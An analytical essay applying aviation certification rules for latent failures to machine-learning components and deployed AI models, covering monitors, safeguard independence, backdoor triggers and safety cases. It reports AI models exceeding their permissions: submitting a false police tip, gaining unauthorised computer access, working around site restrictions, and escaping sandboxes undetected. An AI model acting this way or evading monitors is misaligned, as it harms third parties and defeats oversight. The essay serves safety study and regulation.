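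EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules cover AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

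EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Industry is writing its own standard, with regulators taking part. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both publish aviation standards, have worked on it jointly since 2019 and call it ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

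The most important restriction in these documents is on how severe the effects of a failure can be. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous and C for major, down to E. The first issue of ARP6983 covers only level C and below. EASA will also initially refuse learned components that contain level A or B items, because developers lack accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at those levels. Applicants also may not reduce the level of an item inside a learned component, although aviation practice sometimes allows this for conventional items with independent backups. For now, these limits should keep learned components out of the two-failure catastrophes that the latent-plus-one rule covers.

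### What replaces tracing code to requirements

Under DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. This also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which can contain latent defects. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that nobody can link a neural network's parameters to requirements and tests in this way, partly because different inputs activate different subsets of the parameters.

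EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. Developers also have to show that the component performs well enough on unseen data. Much of the evidence now has to come from the data instead of the code.

Developers therefore write requirements for the data, as they once did for the program. The data must be correct, complete and representative of real operations. Developers keep a separate data set for the final tests, because a network can perform well on examples it has seen but poorly on new ones.

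To decide what "complete" means, developers define an operational design domain, a detailed list of the conditions in which the component has to work. For a runway camera, it might include the time of day, the weather and the type of runway. EASA expects applicants to show that their coverage of this domain is complete, including for systems that help aircraft avoid collisions (Stefani et al., 2026). A domain with ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, has 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

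Even perfect coverage of the list would not rule out a latent defect. If fresh tar on the runway confuses the network but the list omits surface condition, the test images could cover every combination in the domain and still miss the defect.

Generalisation evidence concerns how much worse a network performs on new data than on the data it learned from. EASA suggests adding this gap to the known error to estimate the error in operation, then using the result to estimate how often the component will fail. It warns that these errors are averages. A network with an average error of 1 in 1,000 might be wrong once in every 1,000 images of every kind, or wrong every time in one rare situation. The second case is the latent defect. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

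Runtime monitoring is meant to catch problems that the earlier evidence did not reveal. The system checks whether each input lies within the operational domain and switches to a safer alternative if it does not. This check is fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, and it does not catch a wrong answer to an input that looks normal. Where a design relies on two components being independent, EASA wants applicants to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. This is sensible because separately written programs often fail together. Operators must also collect data in service to test whether the original assumptions still hold.

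### A hazard assessment for a runway camera

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They assign the system to level A, which is higher than EASA or ARP6983 would currently allow. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, was sponsored by the FAA but does not represent FAA policy.

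Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit. Each unit contains a filter that rejects unusual images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The network is tiny, and its makers reduced each image to 128 grey pixels so that they could analyse the network with a verification tool. They trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator and tested it on 26,396, all showing one aircraft type on one runway. The network's average squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

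If it had made no dangerous error on any test image, the zero-failure formula would support a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in about 8,800 images. Even that claim is generous, because the simulated camera took a picture every second and consecutive pictures are similar. This kind of testing is far from sufficient for a level A function.

Paul and colleagues therefore start from the hazards and trace their causes. Losing the steering commands or receiving wrong ones would be catastrophic. Either could happen if all three units stop giving data or if their combined data is misleading. At the level of the network, the causes they list are small image distortions that the training data did not include and inputs that differ from the training data, for example after someone replaces a sensor.

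They count a wrong answer to a normal but unfamiliar image as a failure condition even though nothing has broken. This is a useful departure from the FAA's definitions, which did not cover the Ariane 5 software because it ran as programmed.

Each failure condition then needs a requirement that addresses it. For example, the training data must include every known natural variation that could affect the network's output, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

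The disagreement check protects well against a broken camera or a fault in one unit. It protects much less against a defect in the network, because none of the listed requirements calls for the three networks to differ. If they are copies, all three may mistake the same painted line for the centre line, and the system would give no warning because their estimates would agree. The cameras' different positions might help, but someone would have to measure by how much. By the FAA's definition, three failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as one, and the airliner rule does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

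The assessment also has to show that no part of the component can do unacceptable harm, including parts that serve no requirement. In ordinary software, engineers can find and remove such parts. Nobody can do this reliably for a network, so Paul and colleagues instead require developers to list every failure condition and mitigate each one, inside the component or downstream of it. They concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove the list complete. The argument is valid if the list is complete, but the list omits latent defects because nobody has identified them.

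### Whether this is enough for narrow, frozen models

Durand and colleagues think a regulator can certify a network without understanding its insides, much as it qualifies a piece of hardware. The network would no longer learn, would always give the same output for the same input, and would do a small job within a larger system. Conventional software would check the network's output and keep it within limits. Developers would then estimate the probability of failure across the operational domain, using simulations concentrated where failures are likely. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a July 2026 article in the trade publication Military Aerospace, also predicted that certification would begin with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

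The limit at level C makes this position much easier to defend. A major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets that rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, and a developer could realistically accumulate those hours in simulation and flight. Statistical evidence at level C can therefore support the whole claim, including the risk from defects nobody has identified, provided that the tests resemble real use.

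But the limit works only if the severity rating is correct. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, the most severe category that the first issue of ARP6983 accepts. A manufacturer that similarly underrated a failure of a learned component could meet the standard and still build a system capable of causing a crash.

The standards are also weak against deliberate defects. Durand and colleagues consider records of the training data good practice but less critical for certification than the finished model and the test data. That is reasonable if everyone involved is honest, but a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger would pass all their tests, and the training records might be the only evidence of it. The first issue of ARP6983 does not cover information security, and the committee approved a subgroup on the subject only in July 2025.

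Critics of the current approach object that it does not estimate how likely a hidden defect is. The ARP6983 committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This is consistent with how aviation has always handled design errors, but it gives engineers no value to use for a learned component when a calculation needs the probability of a latent failure. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes the existing guidance as fragmented, exploratory and especially vague about what should happen after deployment.

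The critics are right that the number is missing, but a narrow, frozen model can be acceptable without it if conventional equipment or a person can reliably take over when the model is wrong. Most of the safety then comes from the fallback, which engineers can analyse by established methods. EASA's proposed third issue also covers operations where nobody is present to take over. In those operations, the fallback would have to be another machine whose errors can be shown to differ from the model's.

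## Applying the hidden-failure-plus-one rule to a deployed AI model

A runway camera performs one task, and its designers can list the conditions it has to handle, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model. Hundreds of millions of people may use the same model to write code, ask about medicines or operate other software, and anything they can type is a normal input.

Suppose people use a deployed AI model a billion times a day. Its parameters stay fixed between updates, and training has left an undiscovered defect in every copy. The FAA wrote the latent-plus-one rule for parts that break, so applying the rule to this model first requires a counterpart for each of its terms.

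### What counts as a failure

Read literally, paragraph (b)(5) does not cover the defect. It applies to parts that stop working as intended, but the model already had the defect when training ended.

Paragraph (b)(1) of the regulation still covers the defect because it applies to any catastrophic "failure condition", which the FAA defines as a condition that failures or errors cause or contribute to. A manufacturer therefore has to show that even a catastrophe caused by a design error is extremely improbable.

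It is also hard to decide what "as intended" means for a model. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Most people would say the model misbehaved, but an engineer checking it against its written instructions might find no clear violation and would have to blame the instructions, much as investigators blamed the requirements for MCAS.

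The right input is also enough to activate the defect without a second failure, just as an ordinary press of the pedal was enough with the jammed rudder valve on USAir Flight 427. The FAA tells manufacturers that they should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in poor visibility. A single failure combined with such a condition generally must not be catastrophic. For a model that its developer offers for almost any request, nearly every input is such a condition. If the hidden defect could cause a catastrophe and nothing outside the model could stop it, the design would violate the ban on single failures before the developer could apply (b)(5).

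### How long a defect can stay hidden

A mechanic can end a relief valve's exposure time by confirming that the valve works, but no existing inspection can do the same for a large model. Scanners and audits find some planted backdoors and miss others, so even after a clean result, the exposure time is still the model's whole time in service.

Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that assumes a failure will stay latent for the life of the aircraft should consider whether periodic maintenance is necessary to avoid undue risk. But no maintenance task restores an AI model to a sound state. Even a new version may have the same defect if the developer built it from the same parameters or training data.

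Developers can at least measure how long they take to notice that a model has misbehaved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude submitted the Philadelphia tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*.

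The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Officials did not explain why. The safeguard that worked was part of the police website, and Anthropic could not have counted on it in advance.

An earlier case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. This incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

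This case is closer to the pattern the airliner rule addresses. A barrier was missing without anyone knowing, and its absence combined with the model's behaviour to cause the incident. Even so, the FAA's definitions would class the misconfiguration as an error, not a failure.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the scan's reliability. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude may also miss certain kinds of failure when it reviews Claude's own transcripts.

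All these delays come from evaluations and internal use, where the company can search its own records. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a model's misbehaviour with ordinary users.

### The unit of use

The airliner limits apply to each hour of flight, and the result for a model depends greatly on which unit is used. At one catastrophe per billion interactions, this model would cause one every day.

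The figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> is acceptable for airliners partly because they fly so few hours by comparison. A fleet of 5,000 airliners might fly 15 million hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 1.5% chance of occurring each year. The model has 365 billion interactions a year. To keep the annual risk the same, the limit would have to be

0.015 ÷ (3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 4 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per interaction,

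which is about 24,000 times stricter.

An average per interaction would also hide how the harm is distributed. A crash normally destroys one aircraft, while a defect shared by all copies of a model could cause harm in thousands of conversations in the same minute. It makes more sense to treat all the copies as one system and set a limit per hour or year of service.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) takes roughly this approach. It proposes that developers of advanced AI make the case that the whole deployment, including human reviewers and other software, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period. Its example of an acceptable probability is 0.1%, which over a year is 15 times stricter than the airliner figure for one failure condition.

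The two figures, however, use different definitions of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues have in mind thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, whereas the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities". A developer who adopted the FAA's definition would have to analyse many more dangers, including some as ordinary as bad advice about medicines.

### Assuming that the defect is present

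Under (b)(5), the developer would first have to show that additional fault tolerance is impractical. Another backup on an aircraft adds weight and wiring, but another filter on a model that runs on the company's own computers is mostly more software, so cost alone would be a poor reason not to add one. False alarms would be a better reason. At a billion ordinary interactions a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would flag a million. If each took a person one minute to review, the developer would need about 2,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

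The 1/1000 limit on the latent failure is harder to satisfy, because it assumes a fleet in which a few aircraft have the failure and most do not. A model's copies either all have the defect or all lack it, so the figure could only describe how confident someone is that the model is sound. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's track record, a developer would need 998 earlier models, all known to be sound, to claim 99.9% confidence in the next one. Nobody can confirm that even one large model is sound, so the only defensible probability for the defect is 1, and the model fails the rule.

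Paragraph (b)(4) contains a more useful idea. The FAA waives the duty to eliminate or shorten a latent failure if the system would meet its safety targets with that failure already present. Nuclear regulators similarly assume that undetectable failures have happened, and the FAA's rule on jammed flight controls assumes the jam. The strongest version of the latent-plus-one rule that transfers to a model would combine these:

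- The developer assumes that the model has a hidden defect, that ordinary use will activate it, and that it will do as much harm as the model's access allows.
- No single further failure may then lead to a catastrophe. At least two safeguards outside the model must each be able to stop it.
- Safeguards that the developer cannot show to be independent count as one.
- For each safeguard, the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1/1000.

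The airliner arithmetic works for the last requirement because safeguards do break. A software update, for example, might stop a filter from receiving part of the traffic. If this happens about once a year and triggers no alert, the developer has to test the filter at least every 8.8 hours. The developer can easily automate this by sending the filter known bad examples every hour. If such a break went unnoticed for 72 days, as the Philadelphia tip did, the failure rate multiplied by the time undetected would be about 0.2, or 200 times the limit.

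Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. A second copy of the model has the same defect, so it is not a safeguard. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not count either, because the refusals depend on the same parameters. Another model from the same developer may not help much. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The incidents involved several models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach data available only for a fee. Models from different companies also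 share many errors.

Better safeguards depend on something other than a model's judgement, such as a spending limit, a permission the model does not have, a delay before an irreversible action, or a person who has to approve it. One faulty update can still disable several of these at once.

This version of the rule suits a model that acts through other software, because the developer can put safeguards between the request and the action. The rule is much harder to satisfy when the model's words themselves cause the harm. If a model gives subtly wrong medical advice, the reader may be the only remaining check. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot comply, since anyone can download the model and run it without the safeguards.

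### Ten activations a day

Suppose the defect activates once in 100 million interactions. Testers who tried 10 million random interactions would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. In public use, it would activate

10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10 times a day.

Suppose also that each activation would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it. The table gives the average time between activations that get through.

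| Safeguards | Number getting through per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| One that misses 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-2</sup> | 100 days |
| Two, where the second misses a tenth of what the first missed | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 2.7 years |
| Two independent ones that each miss 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 270 years |
| Three independent ones that each miss 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-8</sup> | 270,000 years |

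The second safeguard could have the same overall miss rate, 1 in 1,000, in both two-safeguard rows. The interval differs by a factor of 100 only because the second safeguard performs differently on the cases the first one missed.

If the whole deployment counts as one aircraft, the pair of safeguards with overlapping misses lets through about 4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> catastrophes per hour, four times the airliner rule's limit on residual probability. The independent pair lets through 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is well within that limit but still exceeds the overall target of 10<sup>-9</sup> because the defect is certain to be present. Meeting that target would take three independent safeguards.

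The rule for jammed controls would be too weak here. Its limit of 1/1000 on further failures would allow a single safeguard and a catastrophe every 100 days. That limit is reasonable for jams because they are rare.

Showing that the overlap is small takes a lot of testing. To claim with 95% confidence that the second safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases the first one missed, testers need about 3,000 such cases, and the second safeguard has to catch them all. If the first misses 1 in 1,000, they need about 3 million examples of bad behaviour. Collecting these at ten real activations a day would take more than 800 years, so the testers would have to make their own examples, which may not resemble a defect nobody has found. Ruling out a large overlap is more practical, since showing that the second safeguard misses less than a tenth of what the first missed takes only about 30,000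 examples.

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be far too optimistic for a capable model that tries to evade its safeguards. AISI measured a 45% rate of undetected escapes for Claude Mythos 5.2 in its weakest sandbox. At that rate, one safeguard would let through four or five of the ten daily activations.

Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. If only one activation in 100 occurred where it could do catastrophic damage, every interval would be 100 times longer. Large-scale use also produces evidence quickly, because a safeguard that stops ten activations a day raises ten genuine alarms a day. A developer who investigated them promptly might find the defect within days and withdraw the model. But if the safeguard also raises a million false alarms a day, only one alarm in 100,000 is genuine. If the developer took 72 days to notice the defect, it would have activated about 720 times, and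 a single safeguard would have had about a 50% chance of missing at least one activation.

### An attacker who chooses the moment

Every interval in the table is an average over random use. Ordinary users activate the defect only once in 100 million interactions, but someone who knows the trigger can send it at will. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against two such independent safeguards, the attacker would need about a million attempts for the same chance, which is a thousandth of one day's traffic. Many filters also give the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who finds an input that gets through can keep using it.

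An attacker can also wait for a safeguard to fail. Suppose two safeguards never miss anything while they are working, but each is down 0.1% of the time. If the outages are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. With ten random activations a day, one would coincide with a double outage about once every 270 years. An attacker who could tell when both safeguards were down would need only one attempt.

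The trigger could also be a date, as in one of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The defect would then stay inactive for months and activate a billion times on the first day. Two independent safeguards that each miss 1 in 1,000 activations would let 1,000 through. If the flood of alarms led operators to shut the model down within ten minutes, about seven would get through. A fast way to switch the model off is therefore valuable, although it does nothing against an attacker who needs only one success.

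The FAA can leave sabotage to separate security standards because few people get near an aircraft's flight computers, but anyone can open an account with a public AI model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest borrowing the "design basis threat", a defined attacker that the system must withstand. For the model, this attacker might have the trigger, 10,000 accounts and full knowledge of the filters. Analysts would then look for the worst thing the attacker could do instead of calculating an average. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may be difficult to list enough such cases for AI.

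### Safety cases for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues propose a design similar to the one above. They think developers cannot rule out rare inputs that make some AI system in a large population behave catastrophically. They therefore think developers should aim to keep the whole population safe even when individual systems misbehave, much as a car with independent brakes on each wheel can stop after one cable snaps. In their example, other models monitor an AI agent, and three different models would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe.

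The developer first measures how often the models misbehave separately and shows that these events will rarely coincide. It then lists the ways they could misbehave together and has to argue that each is unlikely. The watching models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, or the agent may find a way to fool them all. One malicious prompt or hidden trigger might affect every model that reads it. The models might also deliberately behave well until they have a chance to act together.

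Clymer and colleagues also want developers to release models in stages, so that they can see misbehaviour rising before instances are common enough to coincide. This would work well for the defect in the example, because a release to 1% of traffic would produce 300 million interactions in 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one activation. A staged release would not reveal a date trigger in time, and Clymer and colleagues accept that coordinated misbehaviour could come without warning.

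As with the runway camera, the list may be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues concede this and rate the strength of the argument as moderate at best. They call their own example particularly dubious because the agent and its watchers read so many of the same inputs. But they are too confident that developers can easily verify whether the watchers' mistakes are uncorrelated. Verifying this is easy for common mistakes but could take millions of examples for rare ones. Thorough filtering, their proposed defence against poisoned training data, also seems weaker now that researchers have planted simple backdoors with only 250 documents.

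Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, agree that diverse components make a system more reliable, but say it is very difficult to work out by how much. Diversity therefore improves safety more than it improves confidence in that safety. They also think that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, provide very little confidence. The company and national safety frameworks they examined relied on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding a henhouse, and none mentioned diversity or layered defences.

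They would rather add a guard, a simple and carefully verified component that checks what the main system does. This works well when checking is much easier than doing the task. For example, a few lines of code can enforce a spending limit. But deciding whether a long program contains a subtle security hole may take as much skill as writing it, and a guard with that much skill would probably be another language model. Guards are therefore better at limiting a model's actions than at judging its answers.

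Bloomfield and Rushby's most important criticism concerns what counts as the system. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the dangers depend on where people use it. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where that will be. Bloomfield and Rushby propose analysing a set of representative applications in detail. Users will always find others, but a careful analysis of an AI agent that handles payments would still be more informative than a general claim that the model is safe. They also warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

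Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a different criticism of Clymer and colleagues and the work that followed. They object that these safety cases treat a model as safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to release because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They say a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They also oppose splitting the safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

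The evidence on backdoors supports them, because tests cannot rule out a signature backdoor, while development records can at least make one less likely. Clymer and colleagues do recommend continuous monitoring after release and withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines the case. Aircraft engineers also have decades of evidence about which design decisions prevent accidents, but nobody knows which training decisions reliably prevent hidden defects, so for now a complete development record is better evidence against tampering than against an accidental defect.

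Clymer and colleagues also propose having outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Safety engineers disagree about this proposal. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, want more use of opposing cases. They have the better argument, because the main weakness of any safety case is the danger its writers did not think of, and someone whose job is to find that danger is more likely to look for it.

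### Current practice and proposals

The closest thing developers now publish to a safety case is a risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it independently. The FAA also uses verbal categories but attaches a number to each, whereas a reader of the risk report cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A precise probability of catastrophe would be hard to justify, but developers could publish measured figures for their safeguards, such as miss rates, overlaps and the time between checks.

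They would also have to state exactly what they tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The difference matters because a filter that catches 999 out of 1,000 bad actions cannot stop an action that never reaches it. Anthropic also redacts parts of its risk reports. It said in the Mythos Preview report that internal reviewers and some external ones would see the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

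Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced since the incidents, that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour the classifier can detect, this reduces the exposure time from months to seconds. In October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The FAA prefers this kind of solution because it removes the danger instead of looking for it. Anthropic cannot do the same for customers who pay for a model that can use the internet.

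Outside evaluators now work inside some companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations, which allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Some evidence already suggests that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic discovered the transcripts containing the January incident while assembling material to share with METR.

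Existing rules put more emphasis on reporting. Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess severe risks, arrange outside evaluation in most cases and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither the code nor the law sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe or requires developers to show that a model with a hidden defect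 would still be safe.

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do not limit how long it can go unnoticed. In the Philadelphia case, which was probably too minor for either document to cover, a reporting deadline would have applied to the nine days between discovery and notification, but not to the 72 days before discovery. The US government's new requirement that AI companies notify affected parties, which Ghaffary reported in October in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, also does not limit the time before discovery. A closer equivalent of the airliner rule would set a maximum interval between searches of the records, or between tests of each safeguard.

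Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates.

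The waiting period comes closer than any other part of the plan to limiting latent defects, because it gives people time to find one before the model can influence its successor. A 90-day wait would have been just long enough for Anthropic to discover the Philadelphia tip, but far too short for it to discover the January incident. A fixed wait would be more useful if developers also had to search the model's records and test its safeguards before the wait ended.
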